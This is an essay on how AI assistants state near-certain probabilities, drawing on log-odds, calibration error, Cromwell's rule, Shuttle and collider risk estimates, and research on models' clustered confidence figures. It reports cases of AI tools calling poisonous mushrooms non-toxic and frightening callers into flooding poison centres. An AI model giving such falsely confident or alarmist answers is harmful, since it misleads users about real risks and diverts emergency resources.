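# How AI systems should communicate near certainty and near impossibility

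## Probabilities near zero and one, and what it means to state them well

AI assistants answer many questions whose honest answer is a probability, such as whether a drug will harm someone or whether a contract is valid. Often that probability is very close to 0 or 1 (roughly, below 1 percent or above 99 percent), which makes it harder to state well than a middling one. A few extra digits can represent an enormous difference in risk, and most people have never had reason to learn how small one chance in 100,000 is. Statisticians have studied how to grade such statements, psychologists have studied how people respond to them, and machine-learning researchers have studied whether the confidence a model reports matches how often it is right.

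Suppose someone photographs a wild mushroom and asks an assistant whether it is safe to eat. The assistant might reply that it is 99% sure the mushroom is safe, or 99.999% sure. These figures differ by less than one percentage point, but if each is accurate, replies of the first kind are wrong once in 100 times and replies of the second kind once in 100,000. Someone who ate fifty mushrooms after getting a 99% reply for each would have about a 39% chance of eating at least one poisonous one, if the errors are independent. With 99.999% replies, the chance would be about 1 in 2,000.

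People do ask AI systems whether wild mushrooms are poisonous. 张 and 胡 (2026), in *极其不靠谱！用AI技术识别蘑菇是否有毒风险很高*, a report for Chinese state television, describe a family of three in Guizhou who cooked wild mushrooms in July after an AI tool gave the result "non-toxic". All three fell ill. 人民日报健康客户端's *一家三口AI识菇中毒，4岁女童进PICU* (2026) describes a similar case from Wuhan. The parents, who said they had years of foraging experience, used AI as an extra check. It gave no warning of poison, and their nine-year-old son ended up in intensive care. Xu Peng, a computer scientist in Beijing, told 张 and 胡 that AI's chance of being right is now very high but still not 100 percent. He is correct, but his remark fits both 99 percent and 99.999 percent, and a forager needs to know which it is.

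A single photograph cannot justify either figure at present. In September 2026 the company Quesma gave current models 1,040 photographs of 55 mushroom species and asked them to name each one. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, got the species right on its first guess 65 percent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so 54 percent of the time. Many errors are harmless, such as mistaking one edible bolete for another. But in a companion test, Quesma found that even the most accurate models named an edible species for about 12 percent of the poisonous mushrooms.

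### Odds and log-odds

Percentages squeeze the whole difference between the two replies into the last percentage point. Odds bring it out. The odds of something with probability p are p divided by (1 − p), so 99 percent is odds of 99 to 1 and 99.999 percent is odds of 99,999 to 1. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. With logarithms to base 10, one unit of log-odds is a tenfold change in the odds. (Statisticians more often use the natural logarithm, which multiplies every figure by about 2.3 and changes nothing else.)

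| Probability | Odds | Log-odds | Mirror image | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 0.95 | 10% | 1 to 9 | −0.95 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 2.00 | 1% | 1 to 99 | −2.00 |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | 3.00 | 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −3.00 |
| 99.99% | 9,999 to 1 | 4.00 | 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 | −4.00 |

Each additional nine adds about one unit, and the scale is symmetrical, so "99.9% safe" and "0.1% dangerous" are the same distance from even odds, on opposite sides.

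The log-odds scale matters because it measures evidence. By Bayes' rule, the odds after a new piece of evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. On the log scale, this multiplication becomes addition. Suppose a certain spore colour turns up ten times as often in an edible species as in its poisonous lookalikes. A forager who sees that colour should move from 50 percent confidence that the mushroom is edible to about 91 percent, or from 99 percent to about 99.9 percent. The evidence adds the same amount to the log odds in both cases, but it raises the probability by 41 percentage points in the first and by less than one in the second.

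A change of about one percentage point takes much more evidence near certainty than near 50 percent. Going from 50 to 51 percent takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of only 1.04, while going from 98 to 99 percent takes a ratio of about 2. Going from 99 to 99.999 percent takes a ratio of about 1,000, equivalent to three independent clues of ten to one each. Three photographs of the same cap from the same angle would not count as independent clues, because they show mostly the same information.

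Probabilities of 0 and 1 lie at minus and plus infinity on the log-odds scale, so moving from 99 to 100 percent would take infinite evidence. These probabilities are harmless inside a defined game, where an ordinary die cannot show a seven. But suppose an AI says it is 100% certain that a real mushroom is safe to eat. Anyone who took that figure literally could never revise it, even if a poison centre told them the mushroom was toxic, because infinite odds multiplied by any finite likelihood ratio are still infinite.

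Pollock (2011), in a post on the blog Rationally Speaking, prefers odds for another reason: "95%" invites people to ask why it isn't 94% or 96%, while "5 to 1" passes as a tentative estimate. That advantage probably fades at the extremes, because "99,999 to 1" is hard to take as a rough guess.

Researchers who ask models for their confidence mostly use scales with equal steps in probability, which are too coarse near certainty to distinguish the two mushroom replies. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers ten verbal classes, each a tenth of the scale wide. "Highly likely" covers 0.8 to 0.9, or odds of 4 to 1 up to 9 to 1. "Almost certain" covers 0.9 to 1.0, or odds from 9 to 1 upward without limit, so it includes both 90 percent and 99.999 percent. Grouping these together may not matter much for the multiple-choice questions in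 that experiment, but for a mushroom the difference between them is the only one of interest. A scale of whole numbers from 0 to 100 is slightly better because it includes 99, but it has nothing between 99 and 100, and the six models in *Rescaling confidence* (2026) used only 15 to 28 of its 101 values.

### The event and the answer

A system can use a percentage to give either the probability of an event in the world or its confidence that its own answer is right. The number or phrase a model writes to express confidence in its answer is its stated confidence (research papers call it verbalized confidence).

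The probability of an event can differ greatly from the confidence an assistant should have in its statement of that probability. A patient asks how often a drug causes a certain severe reaction, and the assistant correctly replies that it happens to 1 in 10,000 patients. Suppose the assistant misquotes such figures 1 time in 100. Then the probability of the reaction is 0.01 percent, but the assistant can properly report 99 percent confidence in its answer. Someone could check the first figure by counting patients, and the second by counting how often the assistant's quotations match their sources. Better recall would raise the assistant's confidence without changing the drug's risk. A system can also be nearly certain that a fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads.

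A reply can mislead when it merges the published rate of an event with the system's confidence that it recalls that rate correctly. "I am 99.99% sure you won't have that reaction" sounds as precise as a drug trial, but the system's recall is less reliable than the trial data. The system could instead say, "The published rate is 1 in 10,000, and there is perhaps a 1 percent chance that I have misquoted it, so it's worth checking the leaflet."

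Whether the mushroom is safe to eat depends on more than its species. The species is already fixed, so any doubt about it is doubt about the identification. But ANSES's *Mushroom picking* (2025), a notice from the French health and food safety agency, attributes poisonings to bad storage, undercooking, mushrooms in poor condition and very large helpings, as well as to confusion between species. Even a correctly identified chanterelle therefore carries some probability of making someone ill, which better image recognition cannot remove.

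"Safe" also doesn't specify which harm the percentage refers to. ANSES counted 1,363 people with symptoms who contacted a French poison centre after eating mushrooms in the second half of 2024. Of these cases, 3.1 percent were severe, and three people died, about 1 in 450. The probability of any symptoms can therefore be much higher than the probability of death, and "99% safe" could refer to either. These rates cover only people who were already ill, so they don't give the risk of eating a mushroom meal.

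### Calibration and its usual measure

A system's stated probabilities are well calibrated if they match how often its claims are true, so that 99 percent of the claims it makes at 99 percent are true. *Calibration* in this sense is a property of many answers taken together, so whether a single "99% sure" answer turns out right or wrong neither confirms nor refutes the figure.

Calibration can also be achieved without giving useful probabilities. A model that named the right species 65 percent of the time and attached "65% sure" to every answer would be perfectly calibrated, but the number wouldn't help anyone tell a good identification from a bad one. The model could also lose its calibration if the mix of species changed. In Quesma's companion test, the models correctly named 82 percent of parasol mushrooms but only 46 percent of death caps, which are deadly, so a flat 65 percent would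 be too low for parasols and too high for death caps.

The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It owes much of its currency to *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), and *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) sets out the recipe step by step. Sort the n answers into M groups ("bins") of similar confidence, usually by cutting the scale from 0 to 1 into equal intervals. In each bin, take the average confidence and the share of answers that were right, and note the gap between them, ignoring its sign. Then average the gaps, giving each bin a weight in proportion to the number of answers in it:

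$$ECE = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where |B_m| is the number of answers in bin m. An invented example with 10,000 answers and only two levels of confidence is enough to follow the arithmetic.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6,000 | 4,680 | 78% | 2.0 | 0.6 × 2.0 = 1.20 |
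| 99.9% | 4,000 | 3,960 | 99% | 0.9 | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 |

The ECE is 1.20 + 0.36 = 1.56 percentage points, which most people would call good. But the answers given at 80 percent confidence include 1,320 errors, 10 percent more than the expected 1,200, and those given at 99.9 percent include 40 errors, ten times the expected 4. The 99.9 percent group still contributes less than a quarter of the total, because ECE measures gaps in percentage points, and the gap between an expected error rate of 0.1 percent and an actual rate of 1 percent is only 0.9 points.

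*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a recent introduction to the subject, recommends ECE as a stable measure but adds that the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, may matter more for risk-averse uses, since averaging can hide a large error in one bin. That advice is sound for many purposes, but it does not help in this example. The largest gap is the 2.0 points at 80 percent, so the maximum calibration error reflects the nearly harmless group rather than the dangerous one.

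Binning can also hide overconfidence near certainty. With ten equal bins, all answers given at 90 to 100 percent confidence fall into the last one. Suppose that bin holds 1,000 answers given at 92 percent, of which 939 are right, and 1,000 given at 99.9 percent, of which 980 are right. Average confidence and accuracy are both 95.95 percent, so the gap between them is zero. Yet the answers given at 99.9 percent include 20 errors, when about 1 would be expected at that confidence.

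ECE is still useful for ordinary levels of confidence. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) used it to show that some families of image classifiers are both highly accurate and well calibrated. But a low ECE is weak evidence that a system's "99.9%" deserves belief. Checking that requires counting the errors among the answers given at 99.9% and dividing by the number expected, which is one per thousand answers.

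### From the evidence to the plate

An extreme probability passes through four steps: what the system can justify, what it outputs, how a person reads the output, and what the person then does. A fault at any one step can spoil the result.

The photograph limits how confident a model can justifiably be about the mushroom. Leduc (2026), in *Cueillette de champignons*, points out that a picture doesn't capture smell or the firmness of the flesh, and often misses the sac at the base of the stem, which may be underground. A better model cannot recover a feature the camera missed, but it can ask for another picture. In Quesma's test of free-form replies, GPT-6 Astra asked for more evidence every time its guess was wrong, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so for 81 percent of its wrong guesses.

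A system's output depends heavily on what the prompt or app allows. In Quesma's naming test, models had to answer with only a list of five Latin names, so they could not express doubt. Quesma also asked nine models "What mushroom is that?" about 360 photographs of 19 poisonous species, with no restriction on the reply. Wrong names were still common, but they nearly always came with a warning. Among some 3,240 replies, Quesma found only one dangerous error without a warning, in which Gemini 3.8 Flash identified a brown roll-rim as shiitake. If a developer builds an app that requests only the list of names, its users won't see such warnings.

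*Amatoxin Intoxication and Wild Mushroom Poisoning*, a clinical review, warns that recognition apps may falsely reassure people, leading them to eat poisonous mushrooms or see a doctor too late. Even a reader who correctly understands the probability in a reply may give it more or less weight in a decision than its size suggests.

The forager must finally decide whether to eat the mushroom, throw it away or ring for help, and the sensible choice depends on the stakes as well as the probability. When throwing it away loses only a free dinner and eating it risks liver failure, even a very small chance of poison justifies throwing it away. Doctors in France believe that many foragers are now getting this wrong. The Bordeaux poison centre recorded 211 mushroom poisonings in Nouvelle-Aquitaine in October 2026, against 74 a year earlier, and Leduc attributes the rise to AI identification without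 qualification. Yang (2026), in *Why AI might be behind a surge in cases of mushroom poisoning*, reports only that French specialists suspect this. Yang's wording is safer because a good year for mushrooms would also raise the count.

Too much alarm also does harm. French poison centres have been swamped since the summer by callers asking about yogurt a day past its expiry date or a salad that had a slug in it, according to AFP's *«Manger du moisi, c’est grave?»* (2026). The link to AI is firmer here than for the mushrooms because callers mention it themselves. Jérôme Langrand, who runs the Paris centre, told AFP that at least half say they consulted Google, ChatGPT or the like. Some apologise for ringing about something they had thought trivial until an AI's answer frightened them and gave them the number. The Marseille centre, where calls were recently up 140 percent, has only one phone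 line, which emergency doctors also use when a patient in a coma needs an antidote.

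## How extreme a probability a speaker can justify

A speaker can almost never justify a probability of exactly 0 or 1 for a claim about the world. How close the speaker can get to either depends more on how often similar calculations are wrong than on the number a calculation produces.

### Cromwell's rule

Cromwell's rule is to never give a prior probability (the probability held before seeing the evidence) of 0 or 1 to a claim that evidence could bear on. The statistician Dennis Lindley named it after Oliver Cromwell, who wrote to the General Assembly of the Church of Scotland in August 1650, begging its members to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) restricts the rule to empirical hypotheses, so it doesn't apply to "2 + 2 = 4".

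Someone who is literally 100% certain that a mushroom is safe can never revise that belief, and one line of algebra shows that a probability of 0 is just as fixed. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, with ¬H meaning that H is false, Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E \mid H)\,P(H) + P(E \mid \neg H)\,P(\neg H)}$$

If P(H) is 0, the numerator is 0 and so is the answer. If P(H) is 1, then P(¬H) is 0, the numerator and denominator are equal, and the answer is 1. The evidence has no effect in either case, unless the speaker had also ruled out the evidence, in which case the formula becomes 0 divided by 0 and gives no answer. Lindley suggested leaving a probability of perhaps 1 in a million even for the moon being made of green cheese.

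People can also assign a probability of zero without meaning to. A commenter on the blog post *the dangers of zero and one* quotes an example from the philosopher Haim Gaifman. Jack watches 50 tosses of a coin and concludes that they are random. Jill then tells him that a microchip inside the coin shifts its weight to follow an algorithm, and the algorithm she gives him predicts the next 50 tosses perfectly. Jack ought to believe her, but he had never considered such a coin, and if his prior for it was 0, then under Bayes' theorem no evidence can raise it. A mushroom app that divides 100 percent among the species it covers likewise gives every other species a probability of 0. Another commenter suggests reserving some probability for "something else", based on how often the truth has turned out to be something nobody had listed.

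### The chance that the argument is wrong

Cromwell's rule sets no minimum. Someone who puts the risk of a disaster at 1 in 10⁴⁰ obeys it and may still be wildly overconfident. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to work out the amount of doubt to leave. When a safety report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, they point out, that is the probability if the report's argument is sound. With C for the catastrophe, S for a sound argument and F for a flawed one, the overall probability is

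$$P(C) = P(S)\,P(C \mid S) + P(F)\,P(C \mid F)$$

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 arguments of this quality has a serious flaw, and that if this one does, the catastrophe has a 1 in 100 chance of happening. Then

$$P(C) = 0.999 \times 10^{-9} + 0.001 \times 0.01 \approx 0.00001$$

This is about 1 in 100,000, ten thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. Keeping the two assumptions fixed and varying the reported risk shows where the correction starts to matter.

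| Risk if the argument is sound | Overall risk | Share due to a possible flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 9,100 | 9% |
| 1 in a million | about 1 in 91,000 | 91% |
| 1 in a billion | about 1 in 100,000 | 99.99% |
| "Impossible" | 1 in 100,000 | 100% |

Below about 1 in 100,000, a smaller reported figure hardly changes the overall risk. Only better checking will.

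Ord and colleagues use 1 in 1,000 for both unknowns in their example and get just over 1 in a million. They base the first on the record of mistakes in science and medicine. One statistical model they cite implies that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them got the scrutiny that papers in top journals get. Hospital staff get the dose wrong 1 to 2 percent of the times they give a drug, though they are presumably trying hard. Physicists may well be more careful, but 1 in 1,000 doesn't look pessimistic.

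Flaws can enter at three levels. A calculation can go wrong, as when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric. A model can leave something out. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had neglected the contribution of lithium-7. The background theory can also be inadequate. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years before anyone knew that radioactive decay heats it.

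The other unknown, the risk if the argument is flawed, is much harder to estimate. Alexander (2010), in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, suggests a natural starting point, the probability one would have assigned without the argument. He imagines an election model that gives the incumbent 999,999,999 chances in a billion of winning. If the model is broken, the odds return to roughly 50–50, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of a broken model alone implies about a 1 in 2,000 chance that the incumbent loses. In general, someone who is 99 percent sure that an argument is sound can let it reduce a probability by a factor of about 100 at most.

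Real forecasts have been less extreme than Alexander's, but they raise the same difficulty. Just before the 2016 US presidential election, the Princeton Election Consortium's *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability. What determines the exact number?* defended a 98–99 percent chance that Hillary Clinton would win. It acknowledged that a more conservative assumption would give about 95 percent, and that probabilities above 90 percent are hard to estimate. Clinton lost. A single upset can't show that 99 percent was wrong, and it matters less than the fact that changing one assumption made an upset up to five times as likely.

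Ord and colleagues accept that a flawed argument could overstate a risk as easily as understate it when the estimated probability is middling. But when the estimate is one in a billion, there is almost no room below it, so nearly any correction would raise it.

### Particle colliders

Ord and colleagues were writing in the year that CERN first switched on the Large Hadron Collider. Critics feared that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. An earlier machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven, had raised a similar fear about "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that might convert everything they touched into more of the same. A 1999 analysis put that risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation, on the grounds that cosmic rays constantly cause comparable collisions and the stars have survived them.

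That argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the reported risk. Experts had in fact missed a flaw, the kind of error the formula accounts for. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be around to observe a planet that had not survived. Their corrected argument gave a risk below 1 in a trillion per year, which was lower than the earlier estimate.

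For the newer collider, the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke in Oxford of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). No human argument seems reliable enough to support that number. The written analysis by Mangano and Steven Giddings was better because it gave no number and offered three arguments for safety, all of which would have to fail for a disaster to happen. First, several theories imply that such black holes would decay at once. Second, if they did not decay, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have exposed any danger. Third, if that was wrong too, either they would grow too slowly to matter within the Earth's lifetime, or they would long ago have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

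Ord and colleagues still thought the safety case incomplete. If society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, then with 6.5 billion people alive, the probability of destroying the Earth must stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only 1 in 10,000 arguments this good is flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw must be under 0.15 percent, which they thought too bold to assume without a substantive argument. That probability is the weakest part of their objection, because they admit that hardly anyone knows what value to give it. A critic could reply that physics would have to be wrong in one very particular way for anyone to die, which might make 0.15 percent seem high.

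They also consider whether their reasoning would rule out dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that safe either. They answer that no plausible mechanism connects the pencil to the end of the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as dangerous, and the two risks cancel. That seems right, and it means that the formula is useful only with some account of how the harm could happen.

### The Space Shuttle

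Estimates of the chance of losing a spacecraft can be checked against actual losses, which is impossible for estimates of the chance of destroying the Earth. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the breakup of the Shuttle Challenger in January 1986. In his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and management gave the lower ones. Feynman noted that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

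The available flight record supported the engineers' estimate. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought the failure rate might be 1 in 50 for mature designs and perhaps better than 1 in 100 with special care, but he didn't think 1 in 1,000 was achievable. Each Shuttle also carried two such rockets, which roughly doubled the risk. NASA officials replied that the Shuttle carried people, so its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. He estimated a failure rate of around 1 percent.

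NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times before retiring it in 2011 and lost two orbiters, Challenger and Columbia, a rate of about 1 in 68 flights. Because the loss of Challenger prompted the inquiry, the 110 later flights, one of which ended in disaster, are a fairer test of the estimates. The chance of at least one loss in those flights would have been about 67 percent if the true risk per flight had been 1 in 100, compared with about 0.1 percent if it had been 1 in 100,000. NASA had redesigned the boosters after Challenger, so these were not quite the Shuttles that Feynman had examined, but management's figure still looks far too low.

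Management could not have learned a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 from flight experience, because the shuttle had flown only 24 times before Challenger's last flight. As a rule of thumb, n successes in a row rule out only failure rates above about 3/n, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. For 24 flights, that is one in eight.

### Whether 0 and 1 can be stated at all

Yudkowsky (2008), in *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*, goes further than Lindley and would remove 0 and 1 from the probability scale. Certainty is infinite in log-odds, and he argues that infinity is not a degree of belief, just as it is not an integer. He says a die might land on its edge or be hit by a meteor, so its six faces don't cover everything that could happen. He admits that mathematicians would have to rederive some standard theorems, because they assume that the probabilities of all possibilities add to 1.

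The proposal is unpersuasive as mathematics. Ordinary probability theory gives "it will rain or it won't" a probability of 1, and it gives 0 to a random point landing on any exact spot on a line, though the point must land somewhere. Probabilities of 0 and 1 are legitimate even though they correspond to infinities on another scale. The proposal is much stronger as advice about factual claims, where it agrees with Cromwell's rule. Following it also avoids the infinite penalty that the logarithmic rule for grading forecasts gives to a 0 that turns out wrong.

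Arithmetic is the harder case. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could be 99.99 percent sure that 53 is prime, since that would mean being able to make 10,000 independent, equally certain statements and be wrong about once. de Blanc (2008), in *Infinite Certainty*, describes a friend who said that 7 was prime with probability 1 and agreed to pay $100 if he ever found out otherwise. The friend accepted the same bet on 11, 13, 17 and so on, turned down 27, 33, 39 and 49, and then accepted 51, which is 3 × 17. He said afterwards that he had been awake since the previous day.

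Hallquist (2013), in *Yes, Virginia, You Can Be 99.99% (Or More!) Certain*, replies that the friend lost because he got careless, which doesn't undermine his confidence that 7 is prime. A composite number must have a prime factor no larger than its square root, so checking 53 only requires trying 2, 3, 5 and 7, none of which divides it. Someone who has done that can be extremely sure that 53 is prime without being able to produce 9,999 other statements that deserve equal trust. Hallquist also warns against treating "99%" or "99.9%" as a modest way of saying "certain", since a person who took a 0.1% risk of death every day would on average die in under three years.

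Hallquist has the stronger argument. The two men are really disagreeing about which statements belong in the same group. The group could be statements about numbers that look prime at a glance or statements about numbers that someone has checked by a sound method, and only the first would include 51.

Some tiny probabilities also stay tiny however much one doubts the argument for them. Alexander's example is a lottery with a billion players, one of whom is Bob. The draw may be rigged, but there is no more reason to think it rigged for Bob than for anyone else, so his chance stays at one in a billion. In the formula, his probability of winning is as small if the argument is flawed as if it is sound. Alexander contrasts this with a creationist calculation that put the odds in favour of a creator at 10⁴˒⁴⁷⁸˒²⁹⁶ to 1. The arithmetic may have been correct, but the calculation assumed that all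 the parts of a cell had to come together by pure chance, and it did not allow for that assumption being false.

A speaker can't keep every probability at or above 1 percent, because at most 100 mutually exclusive possibilities can have 1 percent each. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible codes, so even someone who knows nothing about the PIN has to give each code a probability of about 0.01 percent.

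Other writers think that worries about overconfidence go too far. *Advancing Certainty* argues that anyone who doubts a calculated probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ needs a reason for the doubt, and should include that reason in the calculation. That is fair, but the usual rate of error in similar arguments is already a reason, even when nobody can identify the particular mistake. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* criticises the popular idea that someone who won't offer million-to-one odds against something can't think it that unlikely. Most people would refuse either side of such a bet because the possible loss is so large, so their refusal reveals little about their beliefs.

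For logical truths and plain facts, an assistant should usually give no number. Asked for the capital of France, it should say "Paris". "Paris, with 99.9999 percent confidence" would suggest a doubt that nobody has, and the assistant would probably have made up the figure. An assistant that gives no number is still responsible for how certain it sounds. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that a language model owes its users honesty in how it expresses each claim, as well as good calibration on average. By that standard, stating a drug dose flatly when the assistant is unsure of it is worse than giving a rough percentage.

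### What a model can claim, alone and with help

Yudkowsky's test of 10,000 statements works better for an AI model than for a person. People get tired and careless well before finishing, but a popular model answers thousands of similar questions by much the same process, and researchers can count its errors. That error rate limits the confidence the model can justify unaided. If a model misquotes side-effect rates from memory 1 time in 100, it cannot justify 99.9 percent confidence in such a quotation without evidence that this one is more reliable than the rest. Even 3,000 answers without an error support only about 99.9 percent confidence, because a model with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would have about a 5 percent chance of getting them all right.

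The same limit affects the probability of the event itself, though sometimes only slightly. Suppose that whenever this model misquotes a rate, the true risk averages 1 in 500. If it recalls a rate of 1 in 10,000, the formula puts the overall risk for a patient relying on its answer at about 1 in 8,400, which is close enough for most purposes. If it recalls 1 in a million with the same reliability, the overall risk is about 1 in 48,000, roughly twenty times the quoted figure. The model can therefore justify only the first rate.

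Checking a claim can justify a much more extreme probability. The blog post on zero and one raises the question of whether anyone could be 99.99 percent confident that 1159 is prime. A commenter proposed three checks: a short program tested on small numbers, a printed table of primes, and a test worked by hand. He put their chances of failure below 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is below 1 in a million. He had not yet run any of them, and 1159 is in fact composite (19 × 61). Another commenter posted his own program, which correctly classified 1159 as composite, and said that after an hour spent proving it correct he would trust it with very high stakes. Someone then noticed that the program wrongly classified 2 as composite.

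Multiplying error rates is valid only if the errors are independent. If a model is wrong 1 time in 100 and an independent check misses 1 in 100 of its errors, 1 answer in 10,000 will be wrong and undetected. If the check consists of asking the same model again, and it repeats half of its errors, 1 answer in 200 will be wrong and undetected.

A proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof, is a much better second check because it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. When it accepts a proof, the main remaining doubt is whether the formal statement matches the question the user asked. There is also always a small chance of a software or hardware fault. Cook (2010), in *probability a number is prime*, suggests that when a test leaves less than 1 chance in 10⁵⁰ that a number is not prime, a bug in the program is more likely than the test being wrong by chance. A model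 that has used such a test should therefore say that the number is prime, without quoting the 1 in 10⁵⁰ figure.

A cited source helps in a similar way if the model has opened it and the passage supports the claim. The model then no longer relies on its memory, though it may still have misread the page, or the page may be wrong. For the drug question, it could quote the leaflet's "1 in 10,000" and link to the line, so that the patient can check the quotation in a few seconds.

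## Why models' stated confidence clusters on a few round values

Most models almost always state their confidence as 90, 95 or 100 percent, so a model is unlikely to write 99.99 percent even when it has checked an answer well enough to justify that figure. Dai and Wang (2026) call this pattern confidence discretization in *Beyond 0–100* (an earlier version was called *Rescaling confidence*).

Asking models for such a number is a fairly recent idea. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), Lin, Hilton and Evans taught GPT-3 to state its confidence after an answer, as "61%" or "medium". *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) showed that a prompt alone could get usable figures from chat models. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that such figures tend to be too high.

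### How a model produces the number

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one, usually a likely one. The model produces a confidence figure the same way. When someone asks it to rate its confidence in an answer from 0 to 100, it may write "95" because those digits are probable at that point in the text. This process doesn't count how often the model has been wrong before.

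Both an internal signal of whether the answer is right and the frequency of numbers in the training text can make a digit probable. In that text, people write "95%" far more often than "93%" or "99.7%".

There is good evidence that the internal signal exists. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied mainly Google's open model Gemma 3 27B and found that it stores an estimate of its answer's quality at the line break just after the answer, before it reaches the request for a rating. In one experiment, they copied the internal activity at that line break from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one. The stated confidence fell, even though the question and answer stayed the same. The opposite swap raised it. The stored estimate also seems to reflect more than how readily the model produced the answer, since the probabilities of the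 answer's own tokens explained 10 percent of the variation in stated confidence, while the activity at the line break explained 38 percent.

A model's stated confidence can still be poor if it draws on the wrong signal. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) studied three open model families at 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one of them, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity tracked how often it got each question right over 50 attempts, with a correlation of 0.80. A second formula predicted the model's stated confidence. The two formulas relied on almost unrelated patterns of activity, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 would mean the same pattern and 0 no overlap. Using the first signal to correct the stated confidence improved calibration by a factor of 4 to 7.

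Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, conclude instead that DeepSeek-R1-32B has no hidden confidence estimate and must try out alternatives before it can judge its answer. They gave the model 270 questions and measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. When the model answered without reasoning first, AUROC was 0.56, barely better than a coin toss. With up to 500 tokens of reasoning it rose to 0.80, because confidence in wrong answers fell to about 80 percent while confidence in right ones stayed near 95 percent. The experiment doesn't establish their conclusion, because they examined only what the model wrote, and a hidden estimate that never reached the written number would produce the same result. Their advice to let a model reason before it rates its confidence holds whether or not a hidden estimate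 exists.

The clustering on round numbers also appears in models' token probabilities. Dai and Wang recorded the most probable tokens at the point where two open models wrote their confidence. Multiples of five held 92.4 percent of those tokens' combined probability for LLaMA-4-Maverick and 94.1 percent for Qwen3-235B. They think the cause is how often such numbers appear in training text, which is plausible, though they didn't count them. Another possible cause is that people use round numbers to signal that an estimate is rough, so a model that imitates people would round its rough estimates too.

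### How few values models use

Dai and Wang tested six models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions across 57 subjects (from MMLU), 1,319 grade-school maths problems (GSM8K) and 817 questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). After each answer, the model had to rate its confidence as a whole number from 0 (no confidence) to 100 (absolute certainty).

| Model | Commonest value | Its share of reports | Share of the top three values | Values used, of 101 | Entropy (bits) |
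|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 78.2% | 28 | 1.88 |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 81.5% | 24 | 1.71 |
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85.3% | 21 | 1.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 88.6% | 19 | 1.12 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 90.3% | 15 | 1.01 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 92.1% | 17 | 0.95 |

Entropy measures how unpredictable the reports are, and so the most a reader could learn from one. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. If a model used all 101 values equally often, the entropy would be 6.66 bits. The observed entropies, from 0.95 to 1.88 bits, are about what a model would produce if it used only two to four values equally often.

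Easy questions cannot explain all the high confidence ratings, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on only 79 percent of the answers it rated 100. But some of the accuracy results look odd. GPT-5.2 reportedly solved 78 percent of the GSM8K problems, while much older models solve over 90 percent, so findings that depend on accuracy, which the clustering does not, deserve some caution.

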